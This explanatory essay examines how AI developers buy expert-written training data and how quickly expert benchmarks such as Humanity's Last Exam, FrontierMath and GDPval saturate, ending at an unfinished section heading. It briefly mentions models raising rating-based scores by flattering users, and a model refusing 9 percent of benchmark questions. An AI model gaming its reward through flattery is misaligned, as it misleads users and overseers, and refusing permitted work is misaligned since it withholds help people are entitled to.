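# Will AI Exhaust What Human Experts Can Teach It, and How Soon?

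## What do experts supply to AI training, and what would running out mean?

Companies that develop large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train those models partly on material they pay people to create, which the industry calls human data. It includes test questions, ideal answers, grading criteria and judgements about which of two replies is better. Fifteen years ago the typical contributor labelled photographs for pennies. AI companies now also hire doctors, lawyers, mathematicians and bankers, usually through data vendors such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake, which recruit the experts and sell their output.

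If the material works, the model gets better at what the expert meant to teach, and the next expert in the same field has less to add. Whether this process ends, and where it would end first, depends on what experts supply, which depends on how a model learns.

### How a model learns

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned". At first the model's guesses are close to random. Software then gradually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that likely continuations such as "right" or "around" get a higher probability. With enough text, the model learns grammar, many facts and how to imitate most kinds of writing fairly well. OpenAI's *Public Summary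 of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, puts the text alone at more than 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Post-training then shapes the pretrained model with a smaller amount of material made for the purpose. Some of this material is examples to imitate, in which a person writes a request and the reply that a good assistant would give. Other material consists of ratings. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 feature in The Verge, describes how ratings were used to train ChatGPT. Contractors rated replies, a second model learned to predict the ratings, and training rewarded ChatGPT for replies that the second model scored highly.

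That is one form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. In mathematics and programming, the scoring can be automatic because software can check whether an answer is correct or whether code runs. Models improved quickly in both fields. There is no such test for a legal brief, and ratings are a poor substitute because a model can raise its score with tricks such as flattering users.

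Even a company with 10 trillion tokens may have use for a few thousand pages from lawyers. The same disclosure by OpenAI lists, after web crawls, user conversations and synthetic data, work with "experienced professionals to create data representing real-world knowledge work". Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, gave a reason in an October 2025 Conversations with Tyler interview, *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. He divided data into material that a model reads and ways of measuring success, such as a question with its answer or a rubric (a list of criteria with points). He ranked the measures higher because a model can attempt the same problem repeatedly and learn from each score. The web holds plenty of finished contracts, but few of them come with a marking scheme. Foody added that the right approach to many legal problems exists only in practitioners'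 heads. His company sells this kind of data, so his ranking deserves some skepticism, but OpenAI is a buyer and its disclosure confirms that the purchases continue.

### One task from start to finish

Workers on these projects sign confidentiality agreements, so outsiders can rarely trace a task all the way into the training of a commercial model. But the individual steps are well described, and the example of an invented tax lawyer can illustrate them in order. Her case comes from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), which tests AI agents on tax work.

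She begins with a question about Anna, who moved out of her condominium in August 2024 and wants to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. Under the usual US rules, a homeowner who lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale can exclude up to $250,000 of gain.

Next the lawyer puts the question to the model. In Surge AI's test, an agent correctly found that both dates would qualify. It did not mention that Anna would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the tax break after a long enough delay. A practising adviser would care about that omission, so the question is worth keeping. If the answer had included the deadline, the lawyer might have had to start again. Dzieza (2026) reports in *You Could Be Next* that AI developers sometimes want rubrics only for requests their model cannot yet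 handle, which workers call "stumpers".

The lawyer then writes the rubric. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, published the rules that Scale AI gave to 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 questions in law and finance. Each question has 10 to 30 criteria. A criterion covers a single point, has a yes-or-no answer and carries a weight between −10 and 10, with negative weights for faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. A cut-down rubric for Anna, with made-up weights, might read:

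- +9: states that both sale dates meet the residence requirement
- +8: warns that Anna stops qualifying around the end of August 2027
- +3: explains the rule of two years in five
- −7: tells Anna that she must move back in before selling

A grader adds up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets and divides the sum by the total of the positive weights, which is 20 here. An answer that explains the rule and approves both dates but omits the deadline gets 12 out of 20, or 0.6.

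A reviewer checks the work before anyone uses it. For *PRBench*, a second expert edited each question and rubric, software checked the criteria against the drafting rules, and an independent expert then marked each criterion as valid or not. Experts agreed on 93.9 percent of the criteria. *PRBench* is a test rather than a training set, and its questions did not have to be ones that a model fails, but its rubrics show what such work looks like.

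Suppose the model then practises by answering Anna's question eight times, and another model grades the answers. When Akyürek and colleagues compared graders on 101 tasks, the model they chose agreed with experts about as closely as two experts agreed with each other (0.60 against 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1). Say that six of the eight answers score 0.6 and two, which mention the deadline, score 1.0. The training software adjusts the weights to make answers like those two more likely. If all eight had scored 1.0, the software would have had no better answers to favour, and the lawyer's work would not have improved the model. A useful question is therefore one that has a correct, checkable answer and that the current model gets wrong at least some of the time.

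Much professional work does not fit into a single question, so vendors build training environments, which are simulated workplaces or pieces of software in which a model acts and receives a score. Some imitate a commercial product such as Salesforce. Dzieza describes teams of professionals at Mercor who role-play a company, such as a mining firm considering entering the data-centre business, and write a hundred or more documents for it. Another team uses those emails, notes and forecasts to look for tasks that a model fails. Surge AI's tax test has the same structure, with 50 environments and 1,789 files.

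### What the expert hands over

The lawyer supplied several different things in the course of that one task, and she could have supplied others.

| Contribution | In Anna's case | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The rule of two years in five | Text from which the model learns |
| Worked answers | A complete letter of advice, perhaps with the reasoning written out | An example to imitate |
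| Tasks the model fails | The question about the two dates | Something to practise on |
| Rubrics and tests | The weighted criteria | A score for each attempt |
| Preferences | A choice between two letters | A signal of which style or judgement is better |
| Checks on finished work | Finding the missing deadline in a letter | Correction or removal of faulty material |

Many jobs combine them. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, by a research engineer who writes as circe, describes a friend's work for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI. The friend wrote a mathematics question with a single final answer, and a model tried to solve it step by step. He marked the first wrong line and supplied the correct step, and the model tried again from there. Reaching a sound solution typically took up to three or four corrections. Other mathematicians had to approve the question, and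 he earned nothing if the model solved it quickly. In Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI*, emergency physician Alice Chiao describes a similar routine in medicine. She enters cases that puzzled her in practice, looks for a failure, and writes the response she would have wanted.

An expert who adds a fact must know something the model doesn't, but one who chooses between two letters needs only better judgement about that pair, and may be unable to explain that judgement. The economist Tyler Cowen, who hosts Conversations with Tyler, pressed Foody on this point with Kant's argument that no rubric can capture taste. Foody answered that people with taste can repeatedly compare pairs of poems until the model learns their preferences without a written rule.

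### From image labels to specialists

AI developers were paying people to produce training data before chatbots existed. According to *Feeding the machine*, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an early crowdsourcing platform, made it possible to pay thousands of people pennies to label pictures of dogs and cats, and the resulting datasets showed the value of machine learning in the early 2010s. Workers next drew boxes around stop signs and traffic cones for self-driving cars. After ChatGPT launched, developers wanted people to rate chatbot replies. As the replies improved, the raters needed to know more, since judging medical advice takes medical training.

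The turn to specialists accelerated in early 2024, when Scale AI asked Mercor, then essentially a staffing agency, for 1,200 software engineers. Consultants, lawyers and scientists followed as developers tried to extend reinforcement learning beyond code. Rubric writers report spending ten hours or more on a single rubric, and people in the data industry say that AI developers order tens to hundreds of thousands for a training run. Applying a finished rubric is cheap by comparison. *ProfBench* (2025), a test with expert criteria in chemistry, physics, consulting and finance, costs about $12 to run.

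General rating work has continued. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that hundreds of contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies to real users, checking for excessive flattery, among other things. Other contractors review their colleagues' work and look for signs that a chatbot wrote it. According to an internal document, more than ten thousand people worked on some OpenAI projects.

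### Three meanings of running out

An older worry was that developers would run out of pretraining data. In the days of GPT-4 and Claude 3, Palazzolo's *Are We Running Out of Training Data?*, in The Information, reported a forecast in Stanford's AI Index that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text within the year. People have written a limited amount of good public text, and developers may use it up faster than anyone adds to it. But people make expert input to order, so a vendor can commission another thousand tax questions tomorrow. A shortage of text may even raise the demand for experts. By the end of 2025, according to *Feeding the machine*, AI developers had used up the easily accessible data and were spending more than ever on tailor-made material.

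Saying that experts are running out of things to teach AI can mean more than one thing. In the strictest sense, it means that an expert knows nothing the model doesn't. A tax lawyer, for example, could ask the model anything and never find an error she could correct.

A weaker claim is that such knowledge exists but costs too much to find. The two claims are easy to confuse. Cowen asked Foody when the legal scholar Cass Sunstein would no longer be able to ask a question that the best models cannot answer. Foody described a time when Sunstein might have to probe for a week to find a mistake. That search would be expensive, but finding a mistake would show that Sunstein still knew something the model didn't. Dzieza interviewed a linguist whose output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one if he was lucky, because the model found the right papers on every obscure theory or Indigenous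 language he tried. His falling output alone doesn't show whether he had nothing left to teach or needed to search longer.

In the remaining, economic sense, running out means that more expert input no longer improves the model enough to justify its cost. Let *C* be the cost of a batch of expert work, including review and computing, and let *V* be what the resulting improvement is worth to the developer. Buying the work makes sense while *V* is greater than *C*, and the window for a given kind of expert input is the period during which this holds.

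The other two kinds of exhaustion can both help close the window. When an expert has no new facts, the *V* of her facts is zero, and when mistakes take longer to find, *C* rises. But the window can also close while experts still find mistakes easily, if the mistakes affect something few customers need or if synthetic data fixes them for less money. And it can stay open when improvements are small, because each one reaches a vast number of users.

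Developers learn by trial how expert data affects a model. In the usual cycle, according to Dzieza, a developer finds its model weak in chemistry, orders a batch of work from chemists, and pauses the project to see what effect the data has. It may then order more, change the specification, switch vendors or stop. The end of a project therefore does not by itself show that the model has caught up with the chemists.

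*V* and *C* differ between fields, so the windows differ too. Vendors told The Verge in 2025 that demand was strongest where results are both valuable and easy to verify. Software engineering came first, followed by finance and consulting. Law was popular but harder to check. When the linguist's project ended, he saw openings only for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers. Windows also differ within a field. Our tax lawyer may have no facts left to teach about home sales, but her choice between two letters of advice may still be worth buying. A closed window can also reopen. If Congress changed the exclusion, someone would have to rewrite Anna's rubric.

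How closely the windows are linked depends on how far training on one task carries over to others. Foody told The Verge that reinforcement learning has a "limited generalization radius", a view that suits him as a vendor. Daniel Kang, a University of Illinois computer scientist whom the article does not present as a vendor, also expected companies to need new data for each task they want to automate. If practice on Anna's condominium teaches a model to look for lapsing deadlines in every kind of legal work, many windows could close at about the same time. If it teaches the model only about selling homes, developers will have to buy new data for one task at a time in each profession.

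## Do models already know what experts are hired to supply?

If practice on one task carries over to many others, the people who write tasks should notice, because they bring the same knowledge to one model after another. Some do, including a linguist who told The Information in 2025 that a year earlier, while helping to teach OpenAI's o3 model, he could write three to four tasks a week that the model couldn't do. With GPT-5, released that summer, he managed one to two. "It feels like we're training models to replace ourselves," he said. In July 2026 Lora Kelley of The New York Times described a biologist who noticed the same change within months.

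OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives a similar example from software. Dan Shipper, chief executive of the company Every, spent days debugging an app after its launch before one of his best engineers rewrote part of the system. Shipper later went back to the broken version to see whether a model would produce the same kind of rewrite. GPT-5.4 did not, but GPT-5.5 did. Companies pick flattering anecdotes for launch announcements, but this one shows how a problem can stop being useful for teaching models. The engineer's fix could have taught GPT-5.4 something that GPT-5.5 apparently didn't need to be taught.

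### What the trainers' reports can show

The linguist worked in the same field both times, so his two figures compare the models more directly than figures from two different people would. They also rule out exhaustion in the strictest sense, at least for him at that time, because each week he could still do something in linguistics that GPT-5 couldn't.

Measuring how much less he had to teach is harder, because his weekly output depends on how many questions he tries, what share of them the model gets wrong and how many of those failures his reviewers accept. Suppose he tries 20 questions a week, the model fails 20 percent of them and the reviewers accept every failure, which makes four tasks. His output falls to two if the failure rate drops to 10 percent, but also if he tries only ten questions or if a new rule leads reviewers to reject half the failures. Developers do change their rules,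 and weekly totals don't show which of these changes caused a drop.

There are also few witnesses, possibly fewer than it seems, because Dzieza also interviewed a linguist who may be the same man. When a trainer says the work has dried up, the reason may be the buyer's budget rather than the model's knowledge.

Some contractors don't do the work as instructed. One told Cox that they pay no attention and choose between outputs at random or deliberately pick the worst. Another admitted using AI for "a little boost" and shared what they said was a termination letter. This matters for contractors' testimony about the models as well as for training. A contractor who asks a chatbot for a hard question may well get one that chatbots can answer, and could then conclude that the models know everything.

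Other people still found failures easily. *RIP classic benchmarks*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes an experiment in which staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI systems the instruction manual, and asked in which step each part first appeared. The best models scored around 40 percent. Early in 2026, *Things AI models can't (yet) do*, by the blogger foimonkey, reported that models now passed practically every task once used to test them, but listed niche failures, starting with vision. Later models may no longer fail at these tasks. In any case, anyone who can assemble furniture could have answered the IKEA questions, so the failure doesn't show that the models lacked anything a lawyer or biologist would be paid to teach.

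### Physicians against models

An experiment in OpenAI's HealthBench paper of May 2025 comes closer to the position of a paid trainer. HealthBench is a set of conversations about health, with physician-written rubrics that work much like the tax lawyer's rubric for Anna. OpenAI had physicians write some answers to such conversations unaided, and others by trying to improve on replies from models of either 2024 or spring 2025.

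Physicians working unaided scored below the models. When they started from the models' replies, they improved on those of the older models but, on average, not on those of the newer ones.

The low score for unaided answers is weaker evidence than the score for edited ones, because physicians seldom write long chat replies and a rubric with many criteria favours an answer that covers everything. Editing removes much of that handicap, since the physician starts with a full-length reply. Editing also resembles the paid work of writing replies for a model to imitate, and such a reply teaches little unless it is better than what the model would have produced. By spring 2025, physicians on average no longer wrote better replies than the model by this measure, even when they started from its draft.

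OpenAI repeated part of the comparison in April 2026 with a harder test, HealthBench Professional. It has 525 cases in which a clinician consults a chatbot about patient care, documentation or medical research. According to the abstract, as reproduced by the aggregator site Wizwand, OpenAI chose them from 15,079 candidates, and cases difficult for its recent models are about 3.5 times as common as in the original pool. In about a third of the cases, physicians were trying to make the model fail. Three or more physicians wrote and revised the rubric for each case. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the scoring also adjusts for length because longer responses can influence automated grading.

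Physicians in the matching specialty answered every case, with web access and unlimited time, and scored 43.7. GPT-5.4, running in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI had picked cases that were hard for its own models, which makes the 15-point lead more impressive. But these physicians wrote their own answers, as in the unaided part of the 2025 experiment, so the test doesn't show whether a specialist could have improved GPT-5.4's reply.

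The rubrics suggest that one could. The model scored 59, so it missed 41 points on criteria that physicians wrote. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported 60.5 percent for the company's new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which still left about 40 points. Some of the missing points may come from the length adjustment, or from criteria that other physicians would dispute. Still, although physicians did worse than the models at writing answers, they also described, case by case, what the models' answers lacked. Evidently, several physicians revising a list of criteria can specify a better answer than one physician writes alone. So in medicine, experts' worked answers may stop being useful for teaching models well before their rubrics do.

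### Professional work, compared blind

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared models from OpenAI and its competitors with professionals on tasks that take an expert seven hours on average, which is far more work than a chat reply. The tasks come from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers, film editors and concierges. The team chose sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP, then selected the occupations in each sector with the highest total earnings among those done mostly on a computer. GDPval consists of the sort of thing people produce at work, unlike Humanity's Last Exam, which is a collection of very hard academic questions.

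Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts reviewed each task about five times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the published comparisons use 220 of them.

Another professional from the same occupation received the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the pieces. A comparison took more than an hour. Each model attempted each task three times and three people graded each attempt, for nearly 2,000 comparisons per model. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

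In the first results, from September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Graders rated its work better than the professional's or equally good in 47.6 percent of comparisons. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard reports wins separately. Because the 47.6 percent figure includes ties, two equally good workers would each score above 50 percent. For example, if two lawyers tied in 20 percent of comparisons and split the rest evenly, each would score 60 percent. Opus 4.1 was therefore close to the professionals but still behind them.

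Models soon passed the experts. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025), a review that also tested GPT-5.2, discussed a figure of 70.9 percent in December 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI reported 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, 83.0 for GPT-5.4 and 84.9 for GPT-5.5. The best model's share of losses had fallen from 52.4 to 15.1 percent in seven months.

By July, the reported scores no longer compared models with professionals. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.6 gives GDPval results only as Elo ratings, the system used in chess, which rate models relative to one another. GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,748 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,494. Under the usual Elo formula, that gap means graders would prefer the newer model's work about four times in five. Patwardhan and colleagues had anticipated such a switch, noting that stronger models could replace the human baseline so that the test would never hit a ceiling. But such a rating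 can keep rising without showing whether a lawyer could still correct the model's brief.

### What the professionals' wins consisted of

A model can lose to a professional without lacking professional knowledge. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate how bad GPT-5's work was in the cases where it had lost. About 3 percent of the ratings were "catastrophic", which covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. About 26 percent were "bad", meaning unfit for use, and roughly half were "acceptable but subpar". In the remaining 23 percent, the new rater thought the model's work was better than the professional's. That share is about what one would expect, since graders agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time.

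Many of the losses were also easy to fix without an expert. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. The team wrote a general prompt telling the model to convert its documents to images and check them before submitting. This removed the squares and, with a few other technical changes, raised the win rate by 5 percentage points. In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues found that more reasoning effort, again without expert teaching, added up to 6.1 points for GPT-5.

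Other results suggest that the professionals did have something to teach. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) mentions an experimental version of GPT-5 that the company trained further to see if it could improve on GDPval, and it did. Models were also weaker on some work than their averages showed. They won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks got longer, and in some sectors every model had a low win rate.

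The experts' prompts also contained some of their expertise. In a side experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42 percent of their original length, removing hints about where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A lawyer who writes a clear request has already decided which facts matter, and in practice that decision can be a large part of the job. The test also leaves out work that depends on tacit knowledge (know-how that people have not written down) or on talking to other people.

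### Better on average, with something left to learn

A model can match an expert on average long before it has nothing left to learn from her, because doing better on some cases can make up for doing worse on others, where she could still improve its answers.

In a made-up example, the tax lawyer and a model each write 100 letters of advice, and a rubric scores each letter from 0 to 1. Eighty of the clients have ordinary questions, and the other 20 have a complication, such as Anna's lapsing deadline.

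| Type of case | Number | Model's score | Lawyer's score | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Complicated | 20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average over all | 100 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The model wins 80 of the 100 comparisons and leads by 0.10 on average. But if its developer could use the lawyer's letter in the 20 cases where hers was better, the average would rise from 0.82 to 0.88, so those 20 corrections are still worth buying.

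Suppose she now edits all 100 of the model's letters, as the physicians edited replies for HealthBench. She raises the score of each of the 20 complicated letters by 0.3, a total gain of 6 points. In the 80 ordinary letters, she trims explanations that seem obvious to her but earn points under the rubric. Each of those letters loses 0.075, a total loss of 6 points, so the average score doesn't change. The physicians' average result from spring 2025 could conceal a pattern like this, or it could mean that their changes hardly mattered for any reply. The difference matters considerably for training, because with a pattern like this a developer can keep the 20 improved letters and discard the rest, provided that someone can tell which ones improved.

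On GDPval, which tests models on real work tasks, GPT-5.5 lost 15.1 percent of its comparisons with professionals. If its losses were as severe as GPT-5's, then 100 pieces of its work would include roughly four that were bad or catastrophic, seven that were acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and three or four on which another expert would side with the model. The mix may well have changed between the two models. Some of the 85 wins and ties probably had mistakes too, since a grader can prefer a memo that contains errors. The share of losses is therefore a poor guide to how much experts could still correct, and may be too high or too low.

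Finding those corrections means reading a lot of good work. GDPval's graders took 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of work, while a professional took 404 minutes to produce one, so an expert who can no longer write a better brief than the model may still be worth paying to check one. But with four or five serious failures in every 100 pieces, she would spend roughly 41 hours reading about 23 pieces for each failure she found. She could shorten the search by choosing tasks where she expects the model to be weak, as physicians did when they tried to make it fail for HealthBench Professional.

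## How long do tests written by experts stay hard?

Data vendors keep private records of how long experts search before they find something a model gets wrong. The makers of public tests, or benchmarks, do the same kind of search and publish much more about it. They persuade experts to write questions, try the questions on current models and let anyone see how later models score. This gives a rough public record of how much effort it took to find gaps in models' knowledge and how long those gaps lasted.

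### Seventy thousand attempts

The best-documented case is Humanity's Last Exam, a joint project of Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. They called for questions on 16 September 2024 and closed submissions two months later. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, the $500,000 prize fund paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. People whose questions were accepted could also become co-authors of the paper.

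Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The exam covers over a hundred subjects, and mathematics has the largest share of the questions. One question is about how many tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another is about translating a Roman-era inscription.

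Every question needed a short, checkable answer that a quick web search wouldn't turn up. Before submitting a question, its author tested it on several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. All the models had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, since that might be a lucky guess.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong and that went to human reviewers. The public exam has 2,500 questions. That is between five and six attempts for each question the models got wrong, and 28 for each question in the public exam. The number of attempts per accepted question is somewhat lower than 28 because the organisers kept some accepted questions private.

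The linguist's weekly total combined two steps that these numbers separate. About 19 percent of attempts beat the models, and about 19 percent of the questions that beat them ended up in the public exam, so review removed about as large a share as the models did. However, an attempt can be a rewording of an earlier one, and nobody recorded how long each attempt took.

### Fooling models, round after round

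Researchers were collecting questions that defeat a model before ChatGPT existed. In Adversarial NLI, published in 2019 by Yixin Nie and colleagues at Facebook and the University of North Carolina, crowd workers read a short passage and wrote a statement about it. A model then classified the statement as supported by the passage, contradicted by it or neither. Workers saw the model's answer at once and kept writing new statements until it got one wrong, and other people then checked that the model was wrong. The team trained a stronger model, partly on the collected statements, and repeated the process with it.

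Workers needed an average of 3.4 tries and a little over three minutes for each verified success in the first round, and 6.4 tries and about six minutes in the second. By the third round, the team had added news, fiction and other kinds of text, and the overall average stayed at 6.4 tries. On Wikipedia passages, which the earlier rounds had used, the average rose to 7.4.

Facebook turned the method into a public website, Dynabench, in 2020. Visitors could try to fool current models at four language tasks, and the examples that worked were used in the next round of training and testing. Its designers complained that models soon got top scores on fixed tests but still made mistakes that any visitor could find.

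Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam needed about as many attempts per success as those crowd workers, but the tasks were too different for this to show that the search had stayed equally easy. The crowd workers only had to read carefully and beat one model. The exam's contributors had to beat several models, and they failed four times out of five even though they could draw on the most obscure corners of their specialisms. The comparison within Adversarial NLI is cleaner because the task stayed the same, and a single round of retraining there nearly doubled the effort.

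### From 8 percent to 65

When Humanity's Last Exam came out in January 2025, o1 scored 8.3 percent, the highest of the models listed in Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. That score is a poor measure of what o1 knew. The organisers had removed the questions that o1 and its rivals answered correctly, so the score was bound to be low, and Phan and colleagues attribute the remaining correct answers to guessing and random variation between runs of a model. If the organisers had kept the easier questions, the first score would have been higher and the later rise smaller.

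Scores on Humanity's Last Exam began rising at once. In February 2025, a new OpenAI agent that could search the web scored 26 percent (McKenna, 2025, *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam*). Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50 percent by the end of 2025, but progress was slightly slower. On 12 February 2026 the record was 48.4 percent, according to Live Science.

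By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 61.4 percent, on *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, maintained by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. Models do a little better when they can use tools such as web search. The comparison table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0 percent with tools.

Models miss some questions because they refuse to answer them. When testers ran Claude Fable 5 in June, it refused 9 percent of the questions, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports, and still scored 53 percent. The top entries on Artificial Analysis's list avoid this loss by having a second model answer the questions the first refuses.

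### Wrong answers in the answer key

Every model may be marked wrong on a question either because the question is hard or because the models are right and the official answer is wrong. The exam's rule accepted both kinds of question, and the prizes rewarded both.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed odd questions while testing its software on Humanity's Last Exam. It then used one of its agents and outside experts to audit all 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers and supported about half. The other 20 percent or so depended on interpretation.

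One of FutureHouse's examples was a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson. Physicists have only ever made a few atoms of oganesson, which last for milliseconds, and chemists expect it would be a solid rather than a gas, so a different answer would have been reasonable.

The reviewers had little chance of catching such errors. They spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check answers in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also blamed the incentive to write questions that models would get wrong.

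Scale AI responded with its own check and found an error rate of 18 percent, according to an update to the LessWrong post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. Much of the gap between the two audits comes from how many experts must object before a question counts as wrong. Phan and colleagues say their rate rises from 18 to 25 percent if one dissenting expert is enough. They estimate that experts would dispute about 15 percent of the answers in the whole public exam.

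Questions outside chemistry and biology have errors too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how well models explain their reasoning in physics, closely reviewed 99 of the exam's questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible answers. Another team has released *HLE-Verified* (2026), a checked and partly rewritten version of the exam that puts the questions still in dispute in a separate set.

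Errors in the answer key could therefore account for up to half of the 35 points that the best model with tools still misses. They also cast doubt on the claim, repeated by Live Science, that human experts score about 90 percent in their own fields. An expert who reasons correctly will be marked wrong wherever the key is wrong, so 90 percent would be hard to reach in a subject where a fifth of the key's answers are wrong.

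The same flaw is more serious for a developer buying training data, because a model trained on wrong answers learns to give them.

### GPQA, FrontierMath and APEX

GPQA is older, and its questions did not have to be ones that models got wrong. David Rein and colleagues released it in November 2023. Scientists wrote multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and the team tested them on other specialists in the same field and on skilled people outside it. The best-known part is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 especially difficult questions. According to Artificial Analysis, experts with doctorates get 65 percent right on GPQA, and the outsiders get 34 percent even with access to the web. GPT-4 initially scored about 39 percent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed 90 percent in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 96.0 percent in September 2026, missing about eight of the 198 questions.

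FrontierMath is Epoch AI's test of mostly unpublished mathematics problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that all models scored below 2 percent when Epoch AI announced the test in November 2024. In mid-2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. The best model at first scored 6.25 percent on this set, according to Manifold's prediction market page *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

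Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13 percent of the Tier 4 problems. In early 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38 percent. In May, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* put the probability of a score of 90 percent or more by the end of the year at about 4 percent, but in September OpenAI reported 97.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, two of them public, so that score is equivalent to missing one of the other 41.

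Part of the leap came from repairs to the test. According to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review in June, the figure was 42 percent. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, and all scores rose, according to Digital Applied. Professional mathematicians had written and vetted these problems with far more care than Humanity's Last Exam received from its reviewers, who spent only a few minutes on each question.

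Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, written when GPT-5 was current, found that all available models together had solved 57 percent of the problems at least once, and guessed that repeated attempts would never get them past 70 percent. Epoch AI later found faults in 128 of the 300 problems in the lower tiers, or 43 percent. Not every fault made a problem unsolvable, but errors in the answer key probably explain part of the models' apparent limit.

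Mercor's tests are closest to the work that data vendors sell. Its AI Productivity Index, or APEX, came out in the autumn of 2025 with 200 tasks from investment banking, consulting, law and medicine. Practitioners wrote the tasks and graded them with rubrics. GPT-5 led with 64 percent, so the test was never very hard. In January 2026 Mercor released APEX-Agents, which requires a model to work through a simulated company's files and software. The top score at release was 24 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached just under 30 percent in February. These results are too old to show how well the models of late 2026 would do. Mercor also benefits from tests that show how much models still have to learn from professionals.

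The table counts a test as saturated when a model scores 90 percent.

| Test | Release | Best score at release | Later best score | Time to saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% | 96% (September 2026) | 24 months |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | Under 2% | 50% (early 2026) | Not saturated by early 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8% | 61% (October 2026); 65% with tools (September 2026) | Not saturated after 21 months |
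| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | Mid-2025 | 6% | 98% (September 2026) | About 14 months |
| APEX-Agents | January 2026 | 24% | Just under 30% (February 2026) | Not saturated by February 2026 |

### Are the lifetimes getting shorter?

The tests that models have finished have stayed hard for less and less time. Models took more than three years to reach 90 percent on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 2020. They took two years on GPQA and a little over one on Tier 4, although each test is much harder for people than the one before. Three tests are weak evidence of a trend, and they exclude the tests that models haven't finished. One of those is Humanity's Last Exam, which came out about six months before Tier 4, even though Tier 4 contains problems that can take a mathematician days.

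So human difficulty is a poor guide to how long a test will last. It also depends on what score counts as beating the test. If 15 percent of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam are wrong, a model that is always right will never reach 90 percent, and the exam will seem unbeaten long after it has stopped being a useful measure.

Testing companies have had to replace their tests faster than before. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how Artificial Analysis dropped three tests from its main index because the best models had nearly perfect scores, and added harder ones based on business tasks. It kept GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, but has since dropped GPQA Diamond too.

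### Rarer facts or longer work

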